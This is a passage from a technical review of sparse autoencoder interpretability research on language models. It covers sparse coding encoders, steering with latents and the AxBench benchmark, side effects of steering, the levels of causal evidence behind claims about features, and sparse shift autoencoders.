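Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried DL-FISTA on real activations, with dictionaries of 2,048 latents for Pythia-70M and 16,384 for Gemma-2 2B. They trained classifiers on the resulting codes for eight text-classification datasets, covering subjects such as people's professions, product reviews and programming languages. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over three seeds:

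| Model | DL-FISTA | SAE | Probe on raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.38 | 92.21 | 92.21 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 95.79 | 94.63 | 95.62 |

On Gemma, DL-FISTA beat the TopK SAE on all eight datasets and the probe on six. Its average lead over the probe was only 0.17 percentage points, which would rarely justify the extra computation. Its lead over the SAE was larger, but poor SAE training may have inflated it. The Pythia SAEs were trained on 50,000 tokens, whereas Lim and colleagues found that SAEs on the same model were still far from stable after 50 million. Still, the result shows that solving each activation separately is feasible with a dictionary of realistic size.

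Other experiments with slower encoders have had mixed results. O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,896 latents on GPT-2 and had GPT-4o describe 500 latents from each. The median interpretability score was about 0.6 for a standard SAE and 0.83 for one with a hidden layer in its encoder. Full sparse coding scored no better than the standard SAE, which the researchers attributed to poor optimisation. A powerful encoder apparently doesn't have to make features unreadable, though SAEs trained on random networks also get high scores.

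Better codes reliably improve reconstruction. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a step-by-step search over fixed dictionaries reduced the error by 15–25% compared with the trained encoder. The benefits beyond reconstruction are less consistent. In *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, Sun and colleagues (2026) link absorption, splitting and dead latents to using one shared encoder, and propose a compromise that groups related latents. But *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that extra rounds of refinement hardly changed probing scores for BatchTopK SAEs, and that slower inference made splitting worse in one setting.

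The choice of algorithm also matters. Matching pursuit selects one latent at a time, subtracts its contribution and never revises its value. If an activation is 2d₁ + d₂ and the two vectors have a cosine of 0.5, the method gives the first latent a value of 2.5 instead of 2, because it counts part of the second concept as the first. FISTA would correct this in later rounds. Yet Vompa found that matching pursuit did best on Qwen3-4B, an open language model from Alibaba. Replacing the real activations with its reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss by 0.04, compared with 0.10 for TopK and 0.13 for an SAE that revised all its latents together over 16 rounds. Vompa attributes this to a few latents in language models having extremely large values, which matching pursuit removes first. On Gemma-2 2B, however, SAEs based on matching pursuit were worse than ordinary ones at sparse probing,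 despite their better reconstructions.

None of these experiments tests the failure in the three-concept example. In the eight classification datasets, the training and test text come from the same sources, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language. Tests that hold out whole datasets, such as Fomin's, probably include some new combinations. But they also change the topic, style and format, so they cannot show how many errors come from the new combinations.

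## Whether changing a latent changes behaviour as its label says

A latent that often misses its concept could still be a good way to control it. Steering means changing an activation while the model runs in order to change its output. It depends on the latent's decoder vector, whereas detection depends on its encoder weights. In the absorption example, the latent for "starts with S" did not fire on "short", yet its decoder vector still pointed in the right direction. Conversely, a label can accurately describe the text on which a latent fires but be a poor guide to what the model will write when someone turns the latent up.

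### Setting a latent to a chosen value

Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet by fixing a latent at a chosen value, and Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write out the procedure in full. To fix latent f at the value α:

1. Encode the activation h as the code z, rebuild it as ĥ, and record the error e = h − ĥ.
2. Replace z_f, the current value of latent f, with α. Leave every other latent alone.
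3. Decode the edited code and add e back.
4. Pass the result to the rest of the model.

The decoder is linear, so changing one latent changes its output only along that latent's decoder vector, d_f. The original activation is ĥ + e, and the edited one is ĥ + (α − z_f)d_f + e. The whole procedure therefore amounts to

h′ = h + (α − z_f) d_f

If α is 10, the procedure adds 7d_f when the latent is already at 3 and 10d_f when the latent is inactive. Setting α to 0 removes the latent's contribution.

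Step 3 matters because SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly. Without it, the model would run on a degraded activation even when α equals z_f, and a researcher could mistake the damage for an effect of steering.

Many experiments skip the encoder and add a fixed multiple of d_f to every activation. This differs most from fixing the latent's value when the latent is already active. Fixing the value at α = 2 weakens the latent on tokens where its value was 3 but strengthens it on tokens where its value was 0. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, chose addition to avoid this inconsistency.

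### AxBench

The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration showed that steering can work very well for one latent. To find out how well it works for latents in general, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared it in *AxBench* with ordinary ways of getting a model to write about a concept. They sampled the concepts from the labels that the website Neuronpedia publishes for DeepMind's SAEs, taking 500 labels for each of four layers, two each in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

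The model has to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. For each concept, it answers ten instructions at 14 steering strengths. Another language model scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The scores on five of the instructions are used to choose the best strength, and the scores on the other five give the result.

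The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The harmonic mean of scores of 2, 1 and 1 is 3/(½ + 1 + 1) = 1.2, a little below their ordinary average of 1.33. If any score is zero, the overall score is zero. This matters because strong steering often gets the concept into the text by ruining everything else. An answer that only repeats the word "bridge" might score 2, 0 and 0, which gives an ordinary average of 0.67 but an overall score of zero.

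For the methods that need training, Wu and colleagues prepared 144 examples per concept, half of them containing it. Difference in means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it, and adds the result as a steering vector. ReFT-r1, a new method from the same paper, trains one vector both to detect the concept and to make the model more likely to produce the example answers. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training small additional weight matrices. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put it before the user's request. The table gives averages over the four layers, together with each method's ability to detect the concept:

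| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

An answer with no zeros scores at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means at least five in six answers from the SAE-steered models received one or more zeros. Prompting scored even higher on the larger model, at about 1.07.

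The gap between SAEs and difference in means is smaller. Difference in means beat SAEs on about 59% of concepts, counting ties as half, and at the later layer of the 9B model it scored 0.158 while SAEs scored 0.140. Several other steering methods did worse than SAEs, even though they used the labelled examples and SAEs did not.

Every concept came from an SAE label, which favours the SAE because the test never includes a concept for which the dictionary has no latent. But a wrong label puts only the SAE at a disadvantage, because the other methods learn from examples written to fit the label, while the latent's effect doesn't depend on its label. Wu and colleagues accept that shallow or inaccurate labels explain part of the poor result.

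### Why a good detector can steer badly

Labels cannot fully explain how well a latent steers, however. When Wu and colleagues used their labelled examples to choose a better latent for each concept, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917 but steering became slightly worse. Linear probes detected concepts almost as well as any other method but steered worse than the SAEs.

The earlier example with three concepts in a plane shows how this can happen to a probe. The weights that read concept 1 correctly in the training data were (1, 0.58), although the concept's own direction was (1, 0). The 0.58 cancelled interference from concept 2. Steering by adding these weights to the activation adds 1.33d₁ + 0.67d₂, which raises concept 2 by half as much as concept 1. The best weights for reading a concept are therefore not necessarily the best direction for steering towards it. Jørgensen and Hansen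 cite a similar result from brain imaging as their reason for treating decoder vectors, rather than encoder weights, as the SAE's representation of a concept.

SAEs avoid this mistake because they have separate vectors for reading and writing. Their problem seems to be that detecting a concept in the input and producing it in the output are different processes, which may happen in different layers of the model.

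### Latents for input and latents for output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give each latent two scores to separate these jobs. To compute either score, they first use the logit lens, which multiplies the latent's decoder vector by the model's output matrix to show which tokens the vector directly promotes. They keep the top 20 tokens.

The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. To find the output score, Arad and colleagues turn the latent up sharply while the model reads the neutral opening "In my experience,". They then take the highest-ranked token from the list and calculate

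P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is the increase in P over an ordinary run. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the first factor is close to 1 for any token near the top, and the score is roughly the probability of the best token on the list. The calculation takes one run of the model per latent and needs no labelled data.

One latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B fires on "primary" and similar tokens. It has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if it had just read "primary". Another latent, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its list consists of forms of "hair". With steering at a suitable strength, the model continued "She saw" with a coherent description of a girl whose hair was a mess.

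The pattern held in random samples of 100 latents from every layer of the 2B and 9B models. Latents in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third this reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few latents scored highly on both, and those that did often promoted a word that commonly accompanies the expected one. For example, turning up a latent for "contact" produced text about "lenses".

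Arad and colleagues then reran AxBench on the 9B model, keeping only latents with high output scores:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, as Wu and colleagues reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

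Filtering raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31, compared with Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered run. The abstract gives a two- to threefold gain because it compares the filtered latents with the published scores. Much of the improvement over the published scores at layer 31 appeared before any filtering, which Arad and colleagues suggest could be due to different instructions or an inconsistent judge.

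The filter also helps users less than the table suggests. It removes latents that steer badly but doesn't find better ones for the same concepts, so those concepts are dropped. In the random samples, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of latents. The filtered SAE score therefore covers an easier set of concepts than the scores for ReFT-r1 and prompting, which cover all 500. Because the output score depends on a jump in the probability of one of 20 tokens, latents for particular words should also score higher than latents for tone or style.

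The result still explains much of what AxBench found. If most latents mainly represent what the model has read, someone who picks latents by their labels will usually pick ones that cannot steer the model.

### Better labels from human tags

Jørgensen and Hansen kept the SAEs and replaced the labels. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". They counted a latent as predicting a tag for a post if it fired on more than a threshold share of the post's tokens, and looked for the tag that each latent predicts best.

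Their matching score is a version of F1, which combines how many tagged posts a latent finds with how many untagged posts it wrongly flags. They calibrated it so that common and rare tags are comparable, and gave false alarms far more weight than misses. By their formula, for a tag on 10% of posts, one false alarm counts as much as 111 misses. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs from each forum. For every pair, they tried values of α from 100 to 575.

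On several forums, the latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as the LoRA baseline in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. The SAEs nearly matched prompting on the concept score, so the gap came mostly from fluency and following instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the model and do not recommend it for products.

It isn't clear which part of the method produced the gain. The researchers present choosing α separately for each latent as a departure from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues also chose a strength for each concept, though using fewer answers. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference, which is surprising given Arad and colleagues' results. The selected latents steered better than random latents even with their old Neuronpedia labels, so some of the gain came from finding latents that steer well and some from labelling them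 better.

This success also depends on a good deal of supervision, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary:

- Users' tags on large numbers of posts decide which latents to keep and what to call them.
- Ratings from a language-model judge set α for each latent.
- The researchers tuned the other settings by looking at ratings for one layer and seven of the forums. The method also worked on a layer they had set aside.

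Someone with that many tagged posts could also compute a difference in means or fine-tune the model, but the experiment doesn't compare these methods on the same concepts. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's list of Neuronpedia labels. Prompting did better on the Stack Exchange tags than on that list, probably because the tags are simpler, and LoRA might also have done better on them. The comparison shows that some latents can steer well, but not that an SAE is a better use of the tagged posts.

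Jørgensen and Hansen see more value in steering as a check on interpretation. A label that came from one dataset may reflect a quirk of that dataset, but this is less likely if steering with the latent also makes the model produce the labelled topic. Such a result is good evidence for the label but weaker evidence that SAE training found something special, because almost random decoder vectors did as well as trained ones in Korznikov and colleagues' editing test.

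### Readable dictionaries and steerable ones

If labels matter this much, SAEs with more interpretable latents might steer better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* by training 90 SAEs across three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They gave each SAE an average interpretability score from automatic interpretation and a steering score from the AxBench procedure.

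The rankings of SAEs by interpretability and by steering performance had a Kendall correlation of 0.30. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest (0.54) for the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active latents per token, and had disappeared by 520 active latents per token.

The researchers then selected latents by how much turning each one up changes the log probability of the model's most likely next token, whichever token that is. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6, for instance, the latent's score on this measure is ln 0.2 − ln 0.6 ≈ −1.1. Large changes in either direction qualify. Selecting latents this way raised the average steering score on Gemma 2 2B from 0.133 to 0.328, compared with 0.233 for selection by Arad and colleagues' output score.

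The abstract reports a 52.52% advantage over the output score. That figure is the difference between two average gains over no selection, about 128% and, for the output score, about 75%. The steering scores themselves were about 30% higher than with the output score.

Among the selected latents, the correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. Wang, Hu and colleagues conclude that interpretability and usefulness diverge most among the latents that steer best. Noise may be a simpler explanation for part of the drop, because scores from a small selection of latents are noisier, which weakens any correlation. The study compares whole SAEs, so it does not show whether the more readable latents within one dictionary steer better. Its results are still a practical reason not to choose an SAE for steering by its interpretability score.

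### Steering one concept and moving others

AxBench checks whether the chosen concept appears in the text, but not whether other concepts change too. Steering with a latent for science might also make the text more positive, and the judge would not lower the score for that. Someone who wanted to remove a bias or a dangerous skill from a model would need to know about such side effects.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on four known concepts. They generated about 380,000 sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They controlled how often two values, such as science and positive sentiment, occurred together. They trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, and also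 tested public SAEs trained on ordinary text.

As detectors, the latents looked well separated because few of them mixed several concepts, although the concepts were split across many latents. The disentanglement score, which is 1 if a latent helps to predict only one concept and 0 if it helps equally with all of them, was high for every SAE design. Completeness, which is high when a single latent carries a concept, was low, and a classifier generally needed about ten latents to detect a concept as well as it could.

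Based on this evidence, Mueller and colleagues expected that steering a latent might fail to change its own concept but would not affect the others. For each value, they chose the latent that correlated best with it, set that latent to five times its maximum, and added the reconstruction error back. They then used a probe on the model's final layer to measure the change in the log-odds of every value.

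They summarise the changes with two ratios. Selectivity divides a latent's effect on its own value by the sum of its effects on the values of other concepts. Independence divides the same effect by the sum of the effects that latents for other concepts have on that value. Suppose, for illustration, that steering three latents changes the log-odds as follows:

| Latent steered | Science | Positive | Past tense | Selectivity |
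|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | +2.0 | +1.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 / 1.5 = 1.33 |
| Positive | +1.0 | +3.0 | +1.0 | 3.0 / 2.0 = 1.50 |
| Past tense | +1.0 | 0 | +2.0 | 2.0 / 1.0 = 2.00 |

Independence uses the columns instead of the rows. For science, independence is 2.0 / (1.0 + 1.0) = 1. Neither ratio has an upper limit, and a latent with no side effects would have infinite selectivity.

In the experiments, steering usually raised the intended value but also moved many others. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the SAE design and the correlations in the training sentences. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. That total covers seven or more other values, so each side effect can be smaller than the intended one. A shift from past to present tense also adds to the total twice. A few latents were much more selective, with scores as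 high as 1.29. The pattern was similar whether science and positive sentiment rarely or usually occurred together in training, so correlated training data cannot be the main cause.

Mueller and colleagues found little sign that latents interfere with one another inside the model. When they steered two latents at once, the result almost perfectly matched the sum of their separate effects, with R² between 0.98 and 1.00.

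The illustrative table shows that latents can be unselective even when they don't interact. If steering the science and positive latents together changes science by +3.0, positive by +4.0 and past tense by +1.5, these changes are exactly the sums of the latents' separate effects, yet each latent still moves all three values. Suppose a probe measures concept j with weights w_j, and the rest of the model responds roughly linearly. Adding c·d_f to the activation then changes the probe's output by c(w_j · d_f). Two such changes always add up, whichever two vectors a researcher chooses. Selectivity is a much stricter condition because it requires w_j · d_f to be close to zero for every concept except the intended one. Additive effects are therefore evidence about how the model responds to small changes in its activations, but they provide little evidence about the quality of the latents.

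The experiment tested only four concepts, all in grammar-generated sentences, and its final-layer probe measures what the model represents at that layer rather than what it writes. Choosing latents by correlation may also favour those that capture patterns in the input, which Arad and colleagues found to be poor at steering. And because each concept had split across about ten latents, the best single one may carry only a small part of it. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that latents whose vectors resemble a probe's direction for the same concept tend to steer about equally well, and proposes including such split latents, which could partly remedy this last problem. Despite these limits, the experiment establishes its main point that high detection scores, which are observational, did not predict what happened under intervention.

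### Crowded decoder vectors

The formula c(w_j · d_f) might also predict side effects before steering. If a latent's decoder vector overlaps with many directions that later layers are sensitive to, turning up the latent should cause many side effects. Duan tested this on 300 latents in each of four language models by adding each latent's decoder vector to the activation, with α = 1, in a range of contexts.

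Duan used two measures of how cleanly steering a latent works. Stability is the average cosine similarity between a latent's effect on the output in one context and its average effect across contexts. Collateral spread is the number of latents in a later layer's SAE that change noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the output. Duan then used a statistical model to predict both from properties that can be measured without steering, such as how crowded the decoder vector's neighbourhood is.

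In GPT-2, crowding was the best single predictor of how many later latents were disturbed (rank correlation 0.47). In Pythia-70M and Llama 3.1 8B, the best predictor was how strongly the decoder vector directly affects the output tokens. The number of disturbed latents was hardest to predict in Gemma 2 2B.

Choosing latents by their predicted cleanliness gave modest benefits. In GPT-2, the latents predicted to be cleanest were more stable than those predicted to be least clean (0.61 against 0.54) and disturbed about 13% fewer later latents per unit of effect. In Llama, they disturbed 26% fewer but were no more stable. These results may not carry over to the strong steering in AxBench, since a linear approximation becomes less accurate as steering gets stronger. In GPT-2, the reduction in disturbed latents was already smaller at α = 2.

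Crowding also has an advantage, since latents in crowded regions can be easier to steer. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measured the smallest push along a latent's decoder vector that raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. Latents in crowded regions generally needed a smaller push. The rank correlation between crowding and the required push was strongest at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, at −0.55, and was about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. There was no such correlation near the final layers of Gemma 2 2B, and in Qwen3-8B crowding did not predict which of the steerable latents needed a smaller push.

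Khan and colleagues' explanation is that pushing the activation along one decoder vector also moves it along neighbouring vectors. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.5, adding 10 times the first moves the activation by 5 along the second. When the neighbours also promote refusal, this extra movement adds to the steering effect. In support of this, the neighbours of easily steered latents lay about 3.4 times closer to the average refusal direction than the neighbours of hard-to-steer latents.

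That account needs some care, because the language model never runs the SAE, so a neighbouring latent cannot add to the push. Crowding is more likely a sign that the model is sensitive to that part of activation space. A latent whose vector lies near the refusal direction would need a smaller push and would also tend to have neighbours near that direction, so the correlation does not show that the neighbours themselves have any effect.

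Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects, but their results and Duan's together suggest a tradeoff. Crowded latents may be easy to steer for the same reason that steering them causes side effects. Latents that are more repeatable also may not give more consistent control. Lim and colleagues found that crowded latents in Pythia-70M were more likely to return when training was repeated, while Duan found, with a different SAE for the same model, that their effects were less consistent across contexts.

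### The same latent in different contexts

Duan's stability scores for Gemma and Llama were only about 0.2, so the same push changed the output in quite different directions depending on the text. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) studied this variation by removing a latent from many contexts in Gemma 2 2B and comparing how the output changed, and found that few latents had a consistent effect.

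Removing a latent subtracts z_f d_f from the activation at the SAE's layer, so the change is always along d_f. Later layers process this change together with the rest of the context, so its effect on the output can differ between contexts.

Some latents are useful because their effects vary with the prompt. Hoang and colleagues distinguish latents tied to fixed information, such as which country a city is in, from latents that support an operation on whatever the prompt contains. In one of their tasks, the prompt assigns arbitrary labels to sets of words, and the model has to give the right label when a set appears again. Removing nine latents from a TopK SAE cut accuracy on this task from 100% to 18%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 94% on average. The correct answer is a different word in each prompt, so removing the same nine latents lowers the probability of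 different words.

The latents tied to facts had more orderly effects, although these usually spread over several directions. The latents tied to operations mostly had effects with no simple pattern. Readers cannot predict what turning up such a latent will do from a label that names a topic or a word, even if the label accurately describes the text on which the latent fires.

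## What evidence a causal claim about a feature needs

In Mueller and colleagues' experiments, latents that looked well separated as detectors moved several concepts at once when used for steering. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat such failures as instances of a general mistake, in which researchers gather evidence for one question and word their conclusion as the answer to another. Their argument runs as follows:

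1. Statements such as "this latent controls refusal" or "this is the honesty feature" are causal claims. They say what would happen if something inside the model were different.
2. Causal claims differ in strength, and evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one.
3. Evidence of the right strength can still fit several incompatible answers, so researchers must say which alternatives it rules out.
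4. If it has not ruled out the alternatives, nobody can say when the finding will hold on new data.

They conclude that a claim about a feature should state three things, for which causal inference already has names.

### Saying exactly what the claim is

An *estimand* is the quantity that would answer a research question. For a latent labelled "refusal", one estimand is how well its value predicts whether the model refuses. Another is how much the refusal rate rises when a researcher fixes the latent at 10. A latent can score highly on one and close to zero on the other.

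The *intervention class* is the set of changes the claim covers, such as rewriting the prompt, replacing an activation, fixing a latent or editing the weights. If we only test fixing a latent at 10, we still don't know what would happen if fine-tuning removed that latent.

An *equivalence class* is a set of explanations that we cannot distinguish using the available evidence. The two earlier dictionaries, which rebuild the same plane from different vectors, belong to one class if reconstruction error is the only evidence. An estimand is identifiable when every explanation in the class gives it the same value, so reconstruction error alone identifies the plane but not the individual directions.

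### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels. The first, association, is about whether A and B occur together. The second, intervention, is about whether changing A changes B. The third, counterfactual, is about whether B would have been different in a particular case if A had been different. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues apply all three levels to a model that refuses some requests.

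Suppose a probe uses the activations h at one layer to predict whether the model refuses (y = 1). If it succeeds, then p(y | h) differs from p(y), so refusal is readable from this layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might encode something else, such as a violent topic, that affects both h and the decision to refuse.

A steering test replaces h with a chosen value h̃ and compares the resulting refusal rate, p(y | do(h := h̃)), with the ordinary one. The "do" means that the researcher set the value rather than observed it. If the rate rises, the intervention increases refusal on prompts like those tested. This does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work against a new jailbreak.

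The counterfactual question is what change to the activation would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded. We can't answer it from an average effect. Suppose the model refuses 20 of 100 prompts normally and 60 under steering. Steering may have switched 40 prompts to refusal and none to compliance, or it may have switched 60 to refusal and all 20 of the original refusals to compliance. The average effect is the same in both cases, but we would predict very different things about any one prompt.

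Joshi, Mueller and colleagues think most counterfactual claims cannot be verified with current methods. Pearl's procedure for evaluating such a claim is to infer the background conditions of the actual case, make the change, and recompute the outcome with those conditions held fixed. In their view, replacing an activation only makes the change.

That seems too strict for claims about the activations themselves. A model's output depends on its weights, the prompt and any random numbers used to choose tokens. A researcher can hold these fixed, replace h with h̃ and rerun the model, which gives the counterfactual directly. Claims that mention a concept are harder to test. To find out whether the model would have refused *had it recognised the request as harmful*, we need to know which change to h amounts to recognising harm and nothing else. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues themselves say it is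 an open question when the two kinds of evidence coincide in language models.

### What the usual SAE results support

Training an SAE to a low loss shows that a sparse basis can reconstruct the activations well, but the earlier examples of rival dictionaries and absorption show that this basis may not be the only one, or the right one.

An accurate automatic label is also evidence of association. It describes when a latent fires on held-out text, but not what the latent does in the model's computation. Heap and colleagues found that such labels score well even on random networks. The label also depends on the comparison texts. If the honest passages in a dataset are also the formal ones, "honesty" and "formality" describe the latent equally well, and a higher score on similar passages will not show which is right.

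Steering provides evidence about the effects of an intervention. If adding a vector reliably makes a model more polite, the researcher has found a way to control politeness. To claim that the vector is the variable the model itself uses to represent politeness, the researcher needs further evidence, for instance that the vector works on other kinds of text, doesn't change other behaviour and combines predictably with other interventions.

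In one table, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues classify "these features are the unique set of concepts" as a counterfactual claim, but in their appendix they treat uniqueness as a separate problem from having evidence at the wrong level. The appendix's account is better, because even a perfect counterfactual answer about one prompt would not show that no other dictionary fits.

Tasks differ in how uniquely the latents must be identified. A linear classifier can tolerate any invertible linear remixing of its inputs, because its weights can undo the mixing. This helps explain how dense probes can generalise well even when nobody has identified the concepts they rely on. Steering may need only the right subspace for a concept, but editing one piece of knowledge requires the individual latents.

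In a pilot study, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 compare the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Between 47% and 54% of the claims, depending on coding choices, used language that could suggest a higher level of evidence than the method provided. Seven language models repeated the classification with only moderate agreement (0.56 for the wording, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The coding rules also counted "encodes" and "represents" as counterfactual claims, though many researchers use these words to mean "can be read from". The figure is best taken as a measure of how easily readers could be misled, not as an error rate for the findings.

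### Learning concepts from differences

Causal representation learning studies when data are sufficient to recover the variables that produced them. Its theorems usually require something beyond a collection of observations, such as interventions, several environments, time order, or paired observations. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) applies the paired approach to language models.

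Their example is a pair of descriptions, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". Each contains five concepts, but only three differ, because shape and object stay the same. If activations encode concepts linearly, so that h = Ac for a list of concept values c, then

h̃ − h = A(c̃ − c)

and every unchanged concept cancels out. A sparse shift autoencoder trains on these differences instead of on the activations. Its encoder and decoder are both linear, and its latents may be negative, since a change from pink to grey can also run the other way. Training minimises reconstruction error while keeping the average size of the codes below a limit.

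Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues prove that an idealised version, which limits the number of nonzero latents, recovers the concepts that vary, apart from their order and scale. The main assumptions are:

- The model encodes concepts linearly.
- The directions of the varying concepts are linearly independent, so there can be no more of them than the activation has dimensions.
- For any two varying concepts, some pairs change one and leave the other alone, and some do the reverse.
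- The sizes of the changes vary continuously and are not tied to one another in fixed proportions.

In the proof, perfect reconstruction requires the learned code to be a linear transformation of the true changes. Any transformation that does more than reorder or rescale those changes makes the code less sparse on average, so the sparsity limit excludes it.

### When two concepts change together

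A small calculation shows why the last two assumptions matter. Let colour and texture have directions a₁ and a₂. The correct dictionary is {a₁, a₂}, and a mixed one is {a₁, a₁ + a₂}. Both reconstruct every difference exactly, but they may need different numbers of latents:

| How the pairs differ | Average latents, correct dictionary | Average latents, mixed dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Colour alone in half, texture alone in half | 1 | 1.5 |
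| Both always change, by unrelated amounts | 2 | 2 |
| Colour alone in half, both in half, by unrelated amounts | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Colour alone in 30%, texture alone in 20%, both in 50%, always by one equal step | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Only the first set of pairs singles out the correct dictionary. When both concepts always change, the two dictionaries tie, and so would any other pair of independent directions in the plane, apart from a few that match the data by chance. In the third row, texture never changes without colour, so the texture latent could carry some colour as well.

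In the fourth row, each concept changes alone in some pairs, but sparsity still favours the wrong answer because the combined change is common and always the same size. This is the "blue square" problem from the discussion of dictionary size, except that it occurs in differences instead of activations. It may be widespread, since many concepts, such as whether a text is in French, are closer to binary than continuous. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues confirm in their appendix that changes limited to a finite set of values break the assumption.

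Lee and colleagues give an example in which such an ambiguity would matter. A translation model must choose a grammatical gender for "the doctor" in Spanish, and a researcher finds a neuron that makes it choose the masculine form. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. The neuron could then represent "doctor", which would mean the model infers gender from profession and may be biased, or "male", which would mean it is only expressing a gender already given in the text. Intervening on the neuron changes the output either way, so distinguishing the two requires text about men who are not doctors or doctors who are not men.

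### The supervision hidden in the pairs

Sparse shift autoencoders don't require anyone to label concepts or identify which ones changed between the two texts in a pair. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues add that researchers can form pairs by drawing two texts at random from a dataset.

Random pairs of texts may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, however. Two unrelated web pages differ in almost everything, so nearly every concept varies across a large collection. The activations of Gemma-2 2B have 2,304 dimensions. If the model stores more concepts than that, as SAEs were designed to handle, their directions cannot all be independent and the guarantee no longer applies. The three concepts at 120° in a plane already fail this independence requirement. To meet the assumptions, someone has to choose texts in which a limited number of concepts vary, which is a form of supervision. Joshi, Mueller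 and colleagues acknowledge the general point, writing that there is "no free lunch in interpretability".

The experiments relied on datasets with ready-made contrasting pairs. The table shows how closely latents trained on Gemma-2 2B's final-layer activations matched the concept labels, where 1 is a perfect match. Unlike the autoencoders, the linear probe learned from the labels:

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best ordinary SAE | Linear probe |
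|---|---|---|---|
| Words, one concept changes (language) | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Words, up to two concepts change at once | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Words, two correlated concepts change one at a time | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthful and false answers | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The new method's largest gain is on correlated concepts that change one at a time. But when only one concept differs in each pair, every difference already points along a single concept, so the autoencoder mainly has to group the differences. On the four realistic datasets, the method's lead over ordinary SAEs is small compared with the variation between runs, except perhaps for sycophancy, and supervised probes match the labels better than it does.

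Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues also tested steering. They learned a direction for switching from English to French on words for occupations, then applied it to words for household objects. The steered activations were closer to the true French activations than those produced with ordinary SAEs. This is encouraging for transfer, but the two sets of words differ in little except topic. When they gave the autoencoder more latents than there were varying concepts, steering became more accurate even though the match with the labels got much worse, so accurate steering and correct identification of concepts do not always go together.

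The theorem also assumes that researchers know how many concepts vary and how many change in an average pair. In practice they know neither. Training also replaces the count of nonzero latents with the sum of their absolute values, and the proof does not hold for that sum. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues present the experiments as support for the theory and do not claim that their method beats SAEs in general.

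Joshi, Mueller and colleagues point out that a model does not necessarily compute with a feature, even if that feature can be uniquely recovered. Recovering a feature gives researchers something well-defined to intervene on, but they still have to intervene to test whether the model uses it.

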